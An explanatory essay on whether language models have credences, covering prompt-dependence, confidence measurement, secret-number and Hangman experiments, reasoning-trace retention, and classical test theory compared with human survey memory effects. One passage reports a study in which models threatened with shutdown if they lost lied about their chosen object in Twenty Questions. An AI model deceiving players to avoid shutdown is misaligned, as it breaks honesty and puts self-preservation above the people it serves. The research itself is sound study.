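# Context effects in people and in language models, and what persistent memory changes for attributing credences

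## People who remember and models that read a context

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, usually written as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is certain that it will rain tomorrow has a credence of 1 in rain, and someone who thinks the chance is 70 per cent has a credence of 0.7. Philosophers and decision theorists use credences to explain behaviour. They can explain why someone takes an umbrella, for instance, by how confident she is that it will rain and how much she minds getting wet. Researchers who test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now attribute credences to the models too, writing for example that a model is 75 per cent confident in an answer.

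Both people and language models can change their answers when someone rewords a question. This makes it harder to attribute credences to a model, because its stated confidence may not reflect a belief, yet hardly anyone concludes that people believe nothing. One difference that might matter is that a person carries memories, a mood and a body from one question to the next, while a model starts a new conversation with none of these. Whether this counts for or against the model, or is irrelevant, depends first on how people and models each arrive at an answer.

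### How people come by an answer

Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes an experiment in a December 2008 poll that asked people whether they were satisfied or dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country. Among those who had just been asked whether they approved of George W. Bush's work as president, 88 per cent were dissatisfied, compared with 78 per cent of those who had not. The country was in the same state for both groups, and the ten-point difference came from the order of the questions.

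This is a context effect: a change in an answer caused by wording, order or setting, when nothing relevant to the question has changed. The last clause matters. In January 2003 Pew found 68 per cent of Americans in favour of military action in Iraq, but only 43 per cent when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Someone who moves between those two versions has responded to a consideration, which is what a sensible person ought to do. Compare a pair of questions from 2005. Some 51 per cent favoured letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", and 44 per cent favoured letting doctors assist the same patients "in committing suicide". Pew treats these as two ways of asking about one thing, and on that reading the seven points are a framing effect, meaning a context effect produced by two descriptions of the same facts or options.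 (One could quarrel about whether the word "suicide" adds something. The line between a new consideration and a new description is not always sharp.)

The social psychologist Norbert Schwarz argues in *Measurement* that the order of questions matters because respondents can rarely retrieve a ready answer from memory. They form one on the spot from whatever information is accessible at that moment. A question about the president makes information about him more accessible, so it weighs more when they then judge the country.

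The same thing happens with plain facts about a person's own life. Schwarz describes a German study of how much television people watched. One group chose from a scale that ran from "up to 2 1/2 hours" a day to "more than 4 hours", and 37.5 per cent of them reported more than two and a half hours. The other group's scale ran from "up to 1/2 an hour" to "more than 2 1/2 hours", and only 16.2 per cent reported that much. Few people keep count of their viewing, so they estimate, and they take the middle of the scale as a hint about what is normal. The effect grows as memory of the behaviour gets poorer, so what people remember does limit the influence of context to some extent.

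If people have no stored figure for their own television hours, they are unlikely to have a stored credence in each proposition that an interviewer might mention. However, different people answered the different versions of these surveys, so the results show how far a population shifts but give little evidence of how far any one respondent would have moved.

### How a model comes by an answer

A language model is a mathematical function. Keeling and Street (2024) give a compact account of it in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. The input is a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The output is an estimate of the probability that each token in the model's vocabulary comes next. To produce it, the model turns each input token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of blocks, each of which revises every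 list using other tokens in the sequence. It then scores each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

A language model's weights are the numbers that determine how it processes a context. During training, the model predicts the next token in vast quantities of text, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights after each error to reduce it. After training, the weights stay the same across conversations unless somebody retrains the model.

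To get text out, the software draws a token at random, with the probabilities as the odds. Given the question "Who directed Fight Club?", the draw may give "David". The software appends "David" to the question, runs the whole sequence through the model again, and the next draw may give "Fincher". A long reply is a few thousand rounds of this. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If the score for token *k* is *x*ₖ and the temperature is *T*, the probability of that token is

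$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

The lower the temperature, the more probability a model gives its most likely answer. Suppose a model gives "yes" 0.80 and "no" 0.20 at temperature 1. The same weights and question produce the same scores at other temperatures, but "yes" gets about 0.94 at temperature 0.5 and about 0.67 at temperature 2.

The text that goes into the function is the context. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines the context window as all the text a model can refer to when it generates a response, including the response itself. The page likens it to a working memory and contrasts it with the model's training data. What the model learned from that data is in its weights, and Anthropic's tutorial *parametric memory and context* calls this parametric memory. A model can complete "Paris is the capital of" from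 its weights, but it can tell you what you said five minutes ago only if your words are in the context.

Chatbots seem to remember a conversation because the software sends the whole conversation to the model again each time. A section heading in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reads "LLMs are memory-less functions". The model takes a prompt and returns an answer without changing its weights, so somebody has to put whatever the next call needs from this one into the next prompt. According to Anthropic's *prompt caching* page, with each new message the company's coding tool re-sends its instructions, the project's background, every earlier message and the results of every earlier operation.

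Reprocessing a long conversation for each new token would be slow, so the software caches intermediate results from the earlier tokens, known as keys and values. This cache looks like a hidden memory, but in a standard model it adds no information to the text, because the keys and values follow from the text and the weights by fixed arithmetic. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, checked this on six small open models. They generated 30 tokens with the cache and 30 without it, always taking the most probable token to rule out chance, and the two outputs matched token for token. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, but the argument depends on the architecture, not on size.

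As a mathematical function, a model always gives the same probabilities for the same text, but this is only nearly true of services that run models for the public. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so the same text should always get the same answer, yet Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that hosted models' answers still vary. This variation doesn't come from the model remembering anything.

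When someone opens a fresh context, a new conversation with nothing in it from earlier ones, the model's weights, which are the same as before, and the text in the context determine its probabilities. (Experiments with number-guessing games test whether a model also keeps anything that the text does not show.) For a person answering a survey, long-term knowledge corresponds to the weights and the question corresponds to the text, but the rest of her day can also affect her answer.

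### Reading a confidence off a model

Nobody can read a model's credences directly from its internals. Keeling and Street sort the usual indirect methods into three kinds, and each kind depends on a different part of the process above.

The simplest way to measure a model's credence is to ask for it. If someone types "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?" and the model returns "75%", the researcher records 0.75. Keeling and Street object that the reply is randomly sampled. The model could have returned a different figure in the same state, so a single report cannot settle what its credence is.

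Repeating the question deals with that. If a model names David Fincher in 95 of 100 separate trials, the researcher infers a confidence of about 95 per cent. If it names him 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, the researcher infers about 40 per cent. But the result also depends on the temperature, which the user sets. In the example above, changing the temperature would move the share of "yes" answers between 67 and 94 per cent, and a credence presumably belongs to the model and not to the user's settings. Keeling and Street think that sampling at temperature 1 from the full set of probabilities would solve this problem, since those are the probabilities that the model learned. They add that even then nobody has explained why the spread of answers should reflect a degree of belief.

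Researchers with access to the probabilities can skip the draw altogether. They give the model a statement, ask "True or False?", and read off the probability of "True". This sounds like the cleanest of the methods, but the probabilities attach to tokens and credences attach to propositions, and it takes some principle to get from one to the other. Keeling and Street try several. The probability of "Yes" alone won't do, because "sure" and "absolutely" also mean yes. Adding up all the affirmative tokens won't do either, because some probability always goes to irrelevant tokens, so the affirmative and negative totals fall short of 1. One can divide by the total for both:

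$$\text{credence} = \frac{P(\text{yes-words})}{P(\text{yes-words}) + P(\text{no-words})}$$

But this discards "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure", the words that most clearly express a degree of belief. There is also no obvious way to combine a 70 per cent chance of "Yes" with a 12 per cent chance of "probably" into a single number.

Their last objection would remain even if all of those problems were solved. "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" are the same question, but models can give them different probabilities. A rule that takes the credence from one of these prompts favors that prompt for no reason. Prompt-dependence is the model's version of a context effect, in which its answer or confidence changes with the text even though the question is the same.

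Different methods of measuring a model's confidence can disagree. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared the confidence that 30 open models stated, on a scale from 0 to 10, with the probability that the same models gave to their chosen answers in classification tasks. The item-level correlation averaged 0.135, which is close to zero, partly because many models put nearly all their stated scores at the top of the scale, so the scores varied too little to track the probabilities. Telling a model that it was doing well raised its stated confidence without bringing it closer to the probabilities. For many commercial systems, outsiders can get only the stated confidence.

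### Whether there is anything to read

Keeling and Street make three claims and use these difficulties to support one of them. Their semantic claim is that when researchers say a model is 75 per cent confident, they generally mean it literally. They are attributing a mental state of the same kind that people have, one that helps to cause behaviour, rather than using shorthand for token probabilities. Their metaphysical claim is that such states plausibly exist in models, but that the evidence does not settle it. Researchers can train a small detector to tell true statements from false ones, better than chance, by the model's internal activity. That activity therefore contains information about truth, but the information may not take the form of degrees of confidence. Their epistemic claim is that even if models have credences, the three techniques may fail to track them, in which case the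 published figures would be mostly false.

Prompt-dependence might therefore show that a model has no credence, or only that the method used to measure its credence is bad.

The evidence on whether models have credences has improved since 2024. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, games of the deduction game Werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. For each case they asked for 16 outputs, some of them probabilities and the rest decisions, such as whether to test the patient. They then tried to explain all 16 with one hidden number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. Because a single number can encode anything if the rules for decoding it are loose enough, they required that a higher number could only make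 a "yes" more likely. They inferred the number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models the predictions ranked outcomes correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, but the results for weak models were much worse.

Smolin and Wilder also tested framing. They told models to order the test if the chance of disease was above 33 per cent, or that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or that testing was a bet that gained two points if the patient was ill and lost one if not. These instructions are equivalent for an agent that maximises its expected score. Weaker models often needed more confidence to order the test when the choice was framed as a bet. In the strongest models such differences had largely disappeared, and one plainly stated probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power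 of the full set of answers. Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities, whereas Smolin and Wilder compared it with decisions and got their best results from stronger models. These differences may explain why the two teams' findings appear to conflict.

These results make it harder to maintain that the best systems have nothing like credences. They don't establish the mental state that Keeling and Street have in mind, because Smolin and Wilder measure whether talk of belief predicts behaviour. Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept every result and still decline to use the word "belief". The results also don't show that prompt-dependence has disappeared everywhere.

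### A model and a person who both answer 0.80 and 0.60

Suppose someone asks a model, in a fresh context, how likely it is that the Danube is longer than the Dnieper, and the model answers 0.80. In another fresh context, they ask how likely it is that the Dnieper is shorter than the Danube, and the model answers 0.60. Suppose also that the difference is not due to chance, and that each wording gets roughly the same answer however often it is repeated. Now suppose a person gets the same two questions a week apart and also answers 0.80 and then 0.60.

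If a bet wins one pound when the Danube is longer and loses three when it isn't, it is worth taking only for someone whose credence is above 0.75. The person and the model should therefore both accept it on their first answer, 0.80, and refuse it on their second, 0.60. The two numbers also can't both be the credence at one time, because there is only one proposition. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) builds this into its definition of a model's confidence, which gives a credence to a class of prompts rather than to each string of words. The paper then examines whether the confidence a model displays fits any coherent set of credences. If the two river questions belong to one class, no coherent set fits both 0.80 and 0.60.

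The mismatch may seem a stronger reason to deny that the model has a credence than to deny that the person has one. The model's weights did not change between its two answers, so the wording alone must have made the difference, while the person had a week in which to read something or reconsider. The mismatch may also seem a weaker reason in the model's case, because the model had no access to its first answer when it gave the second, while the person could have remembered hers and kept to it. Or the reason may be equally strong in both cases, if the person also put her number together on the spot from lasting knowledge and whatever happened to be on her mind.

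## Number-guessing games and whether the context holds a model's whole state

The idea that only the wording could have moved the model from 0.80 to 0.60 on the two rivers assumes that a model has no state besides its weights and the text. If a model could choose something without writing it down and remember it for the next question, it would have a private state, as people do, and two conversations with identical text could leave it in different states. Researchers have tested for this by telling models to keep a secret.

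### Thinking of a number from 1 to 10

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a whole number between 1 and 10 without revealing it. After an acknowledgement that the model had thought of one, they asked a single question, which was whether the number was 1 in some runs, 2 in others, and so on. They did 200 runs for each number and counted how often the model answered yes.

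Nobody can look inside a player's head to see the number, but if there is one, the ten frequencies have to obey a rule. Suppose a person plays many times, always chooses before she hears the question, and answers honestly. She says yes to "Is it 7?" exactly when she has chosen 7. If she chooses 7 in 40 per cent of games, she says yes to that question 40 per cent of the time, and the same goes for every other number. So

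$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes to } i) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{chose } i) = 1$$

because in each game she chooses exactly one of the ten. It doesn't matter how lopsided her choices are. Someone who always picks 7 gets 1 from that question and 0 from the other nine. (Huang and colleagues derived this figure for people and did not measure it.)

Seven of the 17 models never answered "yes" to any number, which gives a sum of 0. Another four had sums within 0.05 of zero. One of these is printed as −0.005, which must be an error, since frequencies can't have a negative sum. Huang and colleagues suggest that these models answer "no" because any particular guess at a number from 1 to 10 is probably wrong. Each "no" is reasonable on its own, but together they rule out every number.

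The other six models had sums of 0.205 (o3-mini), 0.465 (Llama 3.1 70B), 0.640 (DeepSeek-R1), 0.980 (Llama 3.1 8B), 1.085 (the August 2024 version of GPT-4o) and 1.195 (Llama 3.1 405B). The GPT-4o version's answers look a lot like those of a person who favours 7. It answered yes to 7 in 60.5 per cent of runs, to 6 in 20 per cent and to 8 in 12.5 per cent. But Huang and colleagues got very different sums from this model when they changed the range of numbers, whereas the sum for anyone who has really chosen a number is 1 whatever the range.

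| Highest number allowed | Sum of "yes" frequencies |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.18 |
| 5 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 2.025 |
| 10 | 1.085 |
| 20 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.005 |

The value at 10 therefore looks like a coincidence. The test can reveal that a player hasn't chosen a number or is lying, but even a sum that stayed at 1 throughout would not prove that the model had chosen one. A program that rolled a ten-sided die after each question and answered yes on a 1 would score exactly 1 in the original game without ever having a number in mind.

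Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, points out that in a standard model the text so far fixes the internal state. If a model is told to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE", every run that gets that far has the same text and so the same state. If one run later gives 3 and another gives 7, the difference arose after "DONE", when the software drew the final answer at random. The model's internal activity at "DONE" could still encode a number, but it would have to be the same number in every run, as with the person who always picks 7, and the later answers should then all agree.

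Shkolnikov ran this test on two newer models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, with ten numbered options, and the answers spread across the ten. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was number 8, both models could reliably use that information. They gave the stated choice about 99.9 per cent of the answer probability, and when asked instead for the value behind the number, both got it right in all 160 cases.

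### Longer games and self-contradiction

A player who hasn't chosen a number can easily answer one question. Over many questions, she has to keep her answers consistent with each other, and she can check each new answer only against her earlier ones.

Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini to pick an object secretly and then answer questions comparing it with other objects, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant or longer than a tennis court. The software drew the questions at random and ended the game once no object on a list of 60 fitted all the answers, or after 250 questions. GPT-4o mini's games averaged 41 questions, and it contradicted itself in all 200 of them. GPT-4o's games averaged 75 questions, and 13.5 per cent of them reached the 250-question limit.

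A model could also contradict itself because it is bad at comparing objects. To check, Huang and colleagues told GPT-4o at each step which object it was supposed to have in mind. It now finished 21 per cent of its games, but the average number of questions before a contradiction fell from 75 to 68. When they also supplied the correct rankings of the objects, it finished 27.5 per cent and averaged 88 questions. They conclude that the main bottleneck is remembering the object. That is hard to accept, because the model still contradicted itself in nearly three-quarters of its games when given both the object and the rankings. Many of the failures must come from making the comparisons, or from having to make hundreds of them without error, so this game is weaker evidence about hidden state than the number game.

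Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, played five games of Bulls and Cows in Turkish against ChatGPT Voice on 26 November 2026. The host, here ChatGPT, picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits, and after each guess reports how many digits are in the right place and how many are right but misplaced. A program kept track of which numbers were still possible. ChatGPT's answers became contradictory in all five games, between the fourth turn and the seventh. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only candidate, but when the program guessed 73685, ChatGPT replied that two digits were in the right place. When the players gave up and asked for the number, ChatGPT gave one that contradicted at least four of its own answers in four of the games, and in the fifth it replied that it had forgotten. This was a small test, with five games on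 one account, and models are prone to errors when scoring five digits in any case.

Their simulations show that even perfect play would not have settled the question. One simulated host has no secret number. For each guess, it picks a random number that fits all its previous answers and scores the guess against that number. This host never contradicts itself, and the simulated player needed an average of 5.92 guesses to beat it, the same as against a host with a real secret. A model that tracked its own answers well enough could therefore play like an honest host without having a number until the last few answers left only one possibility.

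### Hangman and a private written memory

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that no host can run the game properly if its replies depend only on the visible conversation. If the board shows "_ a _", the word could be "cat" or "car". When the player guesses T, a host whose word is "cat" must accept the letter, and a host whose word is "car" must reject it. But the visible text is the same in both cases, so a model that has only that text gives each reply the same probability in both and can't be right for both words. No particular word is guiding the model's replies, although they can still be consistent with one another, as the simulated host in Bulls and Cows shows.

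To test this, they played four turns of Hangman and then split the conversation into branches. In the first branch they asked for the secret word. In each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. All five candidates fitted the board, and one was the word the model had revealed in the first branch. A model passed if it said yes to that word and no to the rest. They ran 50 games for each combination of model and set-up, and compared models that had only the visible conversation with models that also had private text.

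| Games passed (per cent) | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible conversation only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Earlier reasoning kept | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Private memory, rewritten every turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

The private memory is a block of notes, usually under 100 tokens, which the software puts back into the prompt at each turn and hides from the player. In one game it contained the secret word "planet", the letters guessed and the lives remaining. The figures in the table come from a version in which the software made the model rewrite the notes at a fixed step every turn. When writing notes was optional, the model passed between 12 and 78 per cent of games. Existing memory systems that store and retrieve past conversation didn't help (0 to 14 per cent), since the secret word had never appeared there.

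The results were less consistent when the models played a patient with a hidden illness, answering a trainee doctor's questions about symptoms. The same private memory raised the pass rate from 2 to 70 per cent for the smaller GPT-OSS model and from 26 to 96 per cent for the larger, but only from 12 to 18 per cent for Qwen3 32B. Without a memory, Qwen3 32B often revealed the illness in its visible replies.

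The weights were the same with and without the notes, so the improvement came entirely from text. The experiment supports the premise that weights and context make up a model's whole state, as long as "context" includes text that the user can't see.

In November 2025 Baldelli and colleagues also tried Hangman on three commercial chatbots, running GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three played along and admitted when questioned that they had no fixed word. Gemini displays a summary of its reasoning, which showed that it had picked "GALAXY" on the first turn. When asked on the second turn whether the word had an A in it, Gemini answered no because, according to the summary, the word was "JUNGLE".

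### What a reasoning trace adds, and how long it lasts

A reasoning trace is text that many recent models generate before their reply, usually hidden from the user. Within a single reply it works as a notepad, because the model uses everything it has written so far to generate the next token.

In their third experiment, Huang and colleagues adapted a magician's routine in which someone thinks of four numbers, repeats the list, shuffles it, sets one number aside, and discards the others in a fixed pattern until one is left. The arithmetic guarantees that the last number matches the one set aside. Models that answered without a reasoning trace got the two to match in at most 26 per cent of 150 attempts, and most were below 6 per cent. The reasoning models did much better, with DeepSeek-R1 getting a match in all 150 attempts and o3-mini in 145.

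Yet these same two models had sums of 0.640 and 0.205 in the number game, probably because of timing. The magic routine asks for both numbers at the end, so a model can pick four numbers in its last trace and run through the whole procedure there. In the number game, the model is supposed to have chosen its number in an earlier turn. If it picks one only when the question arrives, it has already read the guess, which can influence its pick. This breaks the derivation's assumption that the choice came before the guess.

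So it matters whether a trace survives to the next turn, and this has changed recently. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written for GPT-5.5, describes conversations in which the software carries messages and replies forward but discards the reasoning. OpenAI's current documentation describes a setting that puts the available reasoning from all earlier turns back into the prompt. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, lists this setting for GPT-5.6 and newer. Anthropic keeps earlier reasoning by default for developers who use Claude Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models. It strips the reasoning out for older models, including the Sonnet 4.5 that took part in the Hangman trial. According to Google Cloud's *Thought signatures*, developers who use Gemini models preserve the reasoning by sending back an encrypted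 version of it.

Baldelli and colleagues got 82 to 98 per cent by keeping the reasoning, so a current model could plausibly hold a secret word for a whole game if it first writes the word in its trace. We can't assume the same of every product, since Kocakir and Ugurdag note that nobody has documented whether consumer voice assistants keep reasoning between turns.

A surviving reasoning trace is still text that someone supplies to the model again. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that developers' software receives the reasoning as encrypted blocks and returns them with each exchange. If the software drops the blocks, the model replies without them. Two conversations can therefore look identical on the screen even though the model reads different text in each. If a researcher asks two questions in one thread, the trace from the first may shape the second answer, and she may not be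 able to see how. Asking each question in a fresh context avoids this.

Even when a model's choice is written in its context, the model may later deny it. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) had three models write down their chosen object at every turn of Twenty Questions, then asked about each remaining candidate in a separate copy of the conversation. Under the ordinary rules, no model denied every candidate. When the instructions included a threat to shut the model down if it lost, Qwen3 235B denied every candidate in 42 per cent of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in about 27 per cent, while GPT-4o never did.

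### A secret number and a known fact

Huang and colleagues take their results to show that language models lack something like human working memory, the capacity to hold a thing in mind for a short time. That seems right for an arbitrary choice in a standard model. Nothing in the weights or the prompt makes 4 a better secret number than 9, so a model told to think of a number would have to create something new and then keep it. The question about the Danube and the Dnieper doesn't require this, because whatever the model learned about the two rivers is in its weights, which are present in every conversation. Similarly, a person who couldn't hold a number in mind for a minute might still be quite sure which river was longer.

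Even the models that failed the number game showed lasting dispositions. The GPT-4o version that favoured 7 in the range up to 10 also favoured numbers ending in 7, such as 17 and 37, when the range was wider. This preference is a stable fact about how the weights respond, even though the model chose no number in any particular run. If a model has a credence about rivers, that would also be a disposition, but it would concern a proposition and show up in bets and decisions as well as in a stated number.

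Estimates also differ from secret numbers in that a model can work them out again. Suppose a conversation lists a patient's symptoms, and the user asks for the probability of kidney disease at the third turn and again at the tenth. If nothing relevant has come up in between, the model can arrive at about the same figure both times without having stored it, because the symptoms are still in the context. It can't do this with a secret number, because there is nothing to work it out from. A model can also settle on an answer before writing it. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) tracks the probabilities a model gives to a fixed set of possible answers as it reasons, and counts the model as committed once its preference among them becomes stable. That preference still follows entirely from the weights and the text so far.

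A model can't reliably report a credence that it had earlier but never wrote down. If the user mentions a new test result and then asks how likely the disease had seemed before, the model computes its reply from a text that now includes the result. Treating such a reply as evidence of the model's earlier state is a mistake that Shkolnikov calls "deferred commitment". To find out whether a model's confidence has changed, a researcher has to ask before and after the new information appears, or ask the two questions in separate fresh contexts. If the answers in fresh contexts reliably differ, as 0.80 and 0.60 did for the rivers, an unrecorded change of mind can't explain the difference.

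## Asking the same person the same question twice

A researcher can ask a model the same question about the Danube in a hundred fresh contexts, and no answer will affect the next. She can't do this with a person, because he will soon remember his earlier answers. Yet psychologists who design tests have long wanted to know how people would answer if they could be asked the same question repeatedly without remembering. In 1968 two of them based their theory on an imaginary version of this experiment.

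### Mr. Brown and the United Nations

Lord and Novick explained classical test theory, the most widely used mathematical theory of psychological test scores, with a story borrowed from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. A questioner asks Mr. Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, washes his brain, and asks him again, repeating this many times. Mr. Brown isn't certain how he feels, so he sometimes says yes and sometimes no. If he says yes 60 times in every 100, his "true score" on this question is 0.60.

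In *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, Borsboom traces the need for this story to an idea that psychologists took from astronomy. Astronomers who measure a planet's position many times get slightly different figures. If the weather and the instrument push the readings one way as often as the other, the errors cancel out and the average is a good estimate of the position. Psychologists wanted to treat a test score as a true value plus an error too. But measuring a planet doesn't change it, whereas people who take the same test repeatedly remember their answers, learn and get tired. Most people also take a test only once, so there is nothing to average. The brainwashing supplies many answers, none of which depends on the one before.

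If *X* is Mr. Brown's answer in one round, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and *E* stands for the average over all the imagined rounds, his true score *t* and the error *e* in any one answer are

$$t = E(X), \qquad e = X - t$$

The errors average out to zero here too, but only by definition. Lord and Novick define the true score as the average, so the errors around it have to cancel whatever Mr. Brown is like. An astronomer who assumes that her errors cancel, by contrast, could be wrong, for instance if the telescope is bent.

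Borsboom thinks the story fails even as a thought experiment. Psychologists want to compare a person's true score today with his true score next month, so each score has to belong to a single moment, and all the imagined rounds have to happen at that moment. Mr. Brown would therefore have to travel back in time between rounds, as well as be brainwashed.

It is also unclear why his answers would differ. If he and his surroundings are exactly the same in every round, the variation has no cause, and Borsboom remarks that people would then have more in common with quarks than one might think. If everything can vary, Mr. Brown might take one round under water and another after going deaf, and nobody would call the effects of those changes random error. The usual view is that a few things vary, such as whether he has a headache or children are playing noisily nearby. But the thought experiment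 gives no rule for choosing them, so the theorist lets vary whatever she already regards as error.

Borsboom also objects that even a meaningless test yields true scores. He invents a test that asks whether you would like to be a military leader, whether you are over six feet tall, and what the answer to a simple sum is. The tester adds up the points and multiplies the total by the number of letters in your name. Everyone has a true score on this test, probably a very reliable one, but it measures nothing of interest. Even on a sensible test, the true score can differ from a person's actual condition. Suppose a diagnostic test detects 80 per cent of cases of Alzheimer's disease and misses the rest by chance. A patient who definitely has the disease then has a true score of only 0.80.

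He concludes that a true score is at best a disposition, a fact about what Mr. Brown would do in certain circumstances. Fragility is also a disposition, and we can test a vase for it by dropping the vase, but nobody can put Mr. Brown in the circumstances that would reveal his true score.

### Mr. Brown and a model in fresh contexts

Anyone can ask a language model the same question repeatedly, starting a fresh context each time. This removes the earlier exchange and restores the starting conditions, which for a person would take both the brainwashing and the time machine. The model's answers then vary mainly because its tokens are drawn at random.

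Researchers can repeat a question to a model many more times than to a person. Suppose they put each of the two river questions to a model 500 times, and the averages stay close to 0.80 and 0.60. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap, so the wording must. When a person answers 0.80 one week and 0.60 the next, researchers have only two readings, and the person may have been wavering between those figures on both days. A model's prompt-dependence can look worse than a person's context effect partly because it is much easier to measure.

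Borsboom's complaint that true scores are too easy to come by still applies. The GPT-4o version that favoured 7 in the number-guessing game had a true score for the question "Is it 7?" even though it hadn't chosen a number. So a stable proportion of yeses over many fresh contexts is not enough to show that a model has a credence.

The parallel also fails when the answers agree. If a person has forgotten the first question and still says 0.80 the second time, something in her must have lasted from one answer to the next. If a model at temperature 0 repeats 0.80 for the same text, this is hardly evidence of anything, because the same text has gone through the same function. A program that returned "0.80" whenever it received that exact sentence would be just as consistent. To find out whether a model has a settled view about the rivers, a researcher has to vary the wording, which makes it a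 different test.

Classical test theory doesn't help her here, because it defines a true score for one test at a time. The two river questions therefore have two true scores, 0.80 and 0.60, which conflict only if both questions are supposed to measure the same thing. Borsboom's own account of measurement allows for this. He holds that a test measures an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. On that account, a credence would be a state that helps to produce both answers, and the wording would be a second cause. A gap between the answers is then compatible with a credence, but a larger gap means that the wording has more influence on the answers.

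Mr. Brown also keeps far more than a model does. The brainwashing erases his memory of the question, but he starts every round in the same mood and remembers whatever he read in that morning's newspaper, whereas a model in a fresh context has only its weights and the text that the researcher supplies. His true score could therefore change by next month even if the question's wording doesn't, while a model's stays the same as long as the weights, text and settings do.

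### How often people repeat an answer from memory

In real surveys people keep their memories, so some of their consistency may come from repeating what they said before. This worries survey researchers, who often ask a question twice to see whether opinions have changed or to check how reliable the question is. If respondents repeat a remembered answer, their opinions look steadier than they are.

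Hannah Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, estimated how often people can reproduce an earlier answer from memory. They gave students a web survey in a laboratory. On average 127 questions and 20 minutes after one of the first questions, they asked the students whether they recalled their answer to it, and then asked them to reproduce it. On an 11-point scale, 60 per cent reproduced their answer correctly, but the researchers estimated that only 17 per cent did so from memory.

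The estimate relies on a method that van Meurs and Saris published in 1990. A respondent can reproduce her answer without remembering it, either because she still has the same opinion and works out the same number from it, or because she guesses well. As Rettig, Blom and Höhne (2023), in *Memory Effects*, explain, the method uses the people who say they have forgotten as a baseline. The interviewer asks everyone for their earlier answer, including those who say they don't remember it. The success rate of the people who say they have forgotten shows how well people do without memory, and the researcher subtracts it from the success rate of the people who say they remember. In a Dutch panel, about nine minutes after the first answer, van Meurs and Saris got

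$$70\% - 36\% = 34\%$$

which is twice the later figure. (Rettig and colleagues give the 70 per cent as a figure for all respondents, but the subtraction makes sense only if it belongs to those who said they remembered.) Strictly speaking, the result also applies only to that group, so memory's share in the whole sample would be smaller.

This method can overestimate or underestimate the effect of memory. Van Meurs and Saris found that people who had picked an end of the scale were better at reproducing their answers, as did Rettig and colleagues. Someone who is completely sure of something may well remember saying so, but she could also work out her answer again from her opinion, and the subtraction counts her success as memory. A person who says she has forgotten may still have a faint sense of where on the scale she clicked, which raises the baseline and makes memory look less important.

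Even so, most of the 60 per cent seems to come from something other than memory. Guessing on an 11-point scale would be right only about 9 per cent of the time, so luck can't account for the rest. Most likely, many students still had roughly the same opinion. A German study by Revilla and Höhne suggests the same. After about 20 minutes, 88 per cent of respondents could repeat a rating of their own interest in politics, and the estimate for memory was only about 7 per cent. That scale had five labelled points, which makes a rating easier to repeat correctly.

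Rettig and colleagues asked some members of a German online panel how likely it was, from 0 to 10, that they could help save the environment by buying environmentally friendly products, which comes close to asking for a credence. Other members got questions about their attitudes or behaviour. After 20 minutes, the respondents were good at reproducing their answers overall, though how good depended on the type of question.

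Time doesn't have a simple effect over such short periods. Van Meurs and Saris found that people did worse after longer gaps, but Schwarz and colleagues found no such decline within their survey, and an extra task designed to interfere with memory made no difference. Over months people do forget. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, found that some respondents still remembered their answers after four months, but far fewer than in studies that repeated a question within one survey. Those who couldn't remember were most often wrong by a single point. This is weak evidence that their opinions were steady, because if two answers fell at random on a scale from 0 to 10, a difference of one point would also be more common than any other miss.

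The person who answered 0.80 about the rivers answered 0.60 a week later, an interval between 20 minutes and four months. She may remember her first answer, but it would not be surprising if she had forgotten it. So it matters less than it first seemed that she could have kept to her first answer while the model had no access to its own.

Memory can also make people too consistent. Rettig and colleagues describe research finding that people tend to under-report real changes when an interviewer shows them their previous answer and asks whether anything has changed, apparently because agreeing with the old answer takes less effort than thinking again. If someone says 0.80 twice because she remembers saying it once, we learn almost nothing new about her credence from the second answer.

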